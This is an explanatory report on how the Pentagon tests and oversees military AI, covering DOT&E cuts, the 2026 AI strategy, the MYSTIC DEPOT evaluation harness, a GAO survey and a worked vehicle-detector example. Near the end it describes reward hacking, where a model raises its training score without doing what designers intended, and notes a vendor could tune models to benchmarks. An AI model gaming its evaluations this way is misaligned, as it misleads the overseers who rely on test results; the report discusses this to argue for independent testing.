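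The vehicle detector might not come under DOT&E's oversight. The department can buy new equipment through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO has since asked whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure this oversight happens.

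### The January 2026 strategy and MYSTIC DEPOT

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first and called for an "AI first" force. According to GAO's summary, the strategy includes new timelines for AI development and an order to measure how new AI capabilities affect missions. These measurements could help testers, because a detector can be accurate without helping a patrol. The strategy also calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military uses, and makes a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. Testers would need a definition of objectivity and a way to measure it before they could test for it.

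CDAO had already lost some of its standing in August 2025, when it stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defence and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary also oversees the office that wrote the developmental testing guidebook, and is therefore responsible for both the rapid adoption of AI and much of the advice on testing it.

Two months after the strategy, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness" to test vendors' AI in a standard way. The project is called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'*, 2026). The harness should test new models as soon as they are released, using benchmarks for specific missions (Military Times, *Pentagon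 seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, 2026).

ExecutiveGov reports that the request also says vendors should define clear scoring criteria, use open models as a baseline and make sure that their benchmarks can distinguish different levels of performance. If every model scores between 97% and 98%, for instance, the benchmark is too easy to help a buyer choose. The harness should also show whether people and AI together do better than either alone. For the vehicle detector, that would mean testing the analysts alone, the software alone, and the analysts with the software on the same video.

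It is unclear whether the two agencies have awarded a contract. A harness would make repeated tests much cheaper, but someone would still have to tell the vendor which vehicles matter, how the other side hides them and how many misses are acceptable. The government would also have to keep control of the test data, because a vendor that both runs the harness and sells models could tune its own models to the benchmarks.

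### GAO's survey of ten uses of AI

For its October 2026 report, GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command, about one use of AI each. The cases included weapons for recognising targets and countering camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

In four of the ten cases, respondents said that no requirements matched the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets, its principles for safe and trustworthy AI. Those four systems could still have had other requirements, such as strict accuracy limits. Four respondents said that their offices had not identified operational risks. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.

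Two of the problems respondents described affect testing directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force said vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, and the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. Better contracts could solve the Air Force's problem for future purchases, but probably not for models it has already bought.

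The survey is too small to show how common these problems are across at least 378 uses, and GAO did not present it as representative. Respondents answered between June and August 2025, before the new strategy, but GAO updated its case summaries until March 2026.

The staffing figures cover the central office and do not depend on the sample. CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, officials in four parts of the department had problems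 that they thought the council could have helped with.

GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage, and the department agreed. More staff would not resolve the conflict among the division's aims. The division is supposed to speed up AI adoption through rigorous testing while reducing policy barriers, but a failed test serves rigor at the expense of the other aims.

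### Should users, independent testers or developers judge a model?

Mission owners are best placed to define quality, because setting a minimum detection rate for hidden vehicles requires knowing what happens to a patrol when the software misses one. Users also notice gaps in the data that outsiders overlook, such as a lack of winter flights.

The units that use a tool are less well placed to run the test. A unit that has waited two years for a tool may overlook its faults, or reject it after one memorable mistake. Each unit also mainly knows its own area, and few have anyone who can design a test with 1,000 vehicles. The fact that four offices had identified no risks suggests that people close to a mission don't always think carefully about its risks, although those offices were not necessarily the systems' users.

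The case for independent testers is that most other participants have a reason to want a system to pass. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon weapons buying, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that programme managers and builders may not give an honest view. "You need to have DOT&E to tell you that you tested right," he said. Because DOT&E also reports to Congress, a service cannot easily hide a bad result.

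Hegseth replied that much of DOT&E's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The services have their own testers, so some duplication is likely. But DOT&E's checks are redundant only if the service testers would find the same faults without them, and those testers belong to the organisation that wants the system. If they become less strict without DOT&E's oversight, the effect may not be visible until troops have used the equipment for years.

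A more practical objection to independent testing is that the testers often arrive late and know less about the mission and the model. They can partly make up for this by working with the unit and the contractor from the start, but testers who helped shape a design may be reluctant to fail it. One safeguard is to have some testers advise on the design and others decide whether it passes.

Developers can fix faults early. Machine learning takes many rounds of training and testing, and a contractor that waited for government testers after each round would make little progress. The guidebook recommends testing from the beginning because a mature design is hard to change. Only the contractor can routinely examine the model's internals, unless the contract gives others that access.

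But the contractor's own results are weak evidence for acceptance, even if everyone is honest. The guidebook describes "reward hacking", in which a model improves its training score without doing what its designers wanted, and compares it to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. A contractor whose payment depends on finding 90% of all vehicles faces a similar temptation, because the cheapest way to reach that target is to improve on easy vehicles and neglect the hidden ones.

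The three groups can share the work, as they do in the vehicle example. The unit decides what performance is good enough, the contractor tests every version, and government testers with no stake in the result hold the test data and report the score. NIST already does this independent testing for face recognition, but it lets the agencies that use the software choose the threshold. The department has difficulty finding enough independent testers, and tools such as MLTE can save only some of their time.

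### Does testing slow fielding?

Testing does cause some delay. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the department spent on four contracts for large AI models. Khlaaf was criticizing the department's haste, but the comment also supports the view that proper testing takes time.

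Slow contracting also causes delays. Awarding a contract under the standard federal rules can take up to two years, according to k4i. A fault found late can also cause a longer delay than an early test. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for the department's test policies, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and getting continuous input from users. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) presents them as a way to get weapons to troops faster. The department agreed fully with seven, partly with five and not at all with one.

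Others want testing to become routine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes standard benchmarks for defence AI, so that each programme does not have to invent its own. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues for balancing speed and caution. It also objects that the public lacks even basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and how well they work. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much time testing takes or how many failures it prevents.

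In the vehicle detector example, the answer depends on the length of the test. Suppose 50 hidden vehicles cross the border area each week. Analysts find 60% of them and a good model would find 78%, so waiting for an eight-week test means missing 72 vehicles that the model would have found. But if the model has an undetected fault in winter, and analysts who rely on it find only 40%, they would miss 260 more vehicles over a 26-week winter than without it.

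The eight-week delay is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 22%, assuming the test is sure to catch the fault and nobody would otherwise notice it until spring. But the testers spend most of the eight weeks filming and labelling, which they can do while the contractor is still training the model. If only one week of testing remains after delivery, the loss from the delay is nine vehicles, and the test is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 3%.
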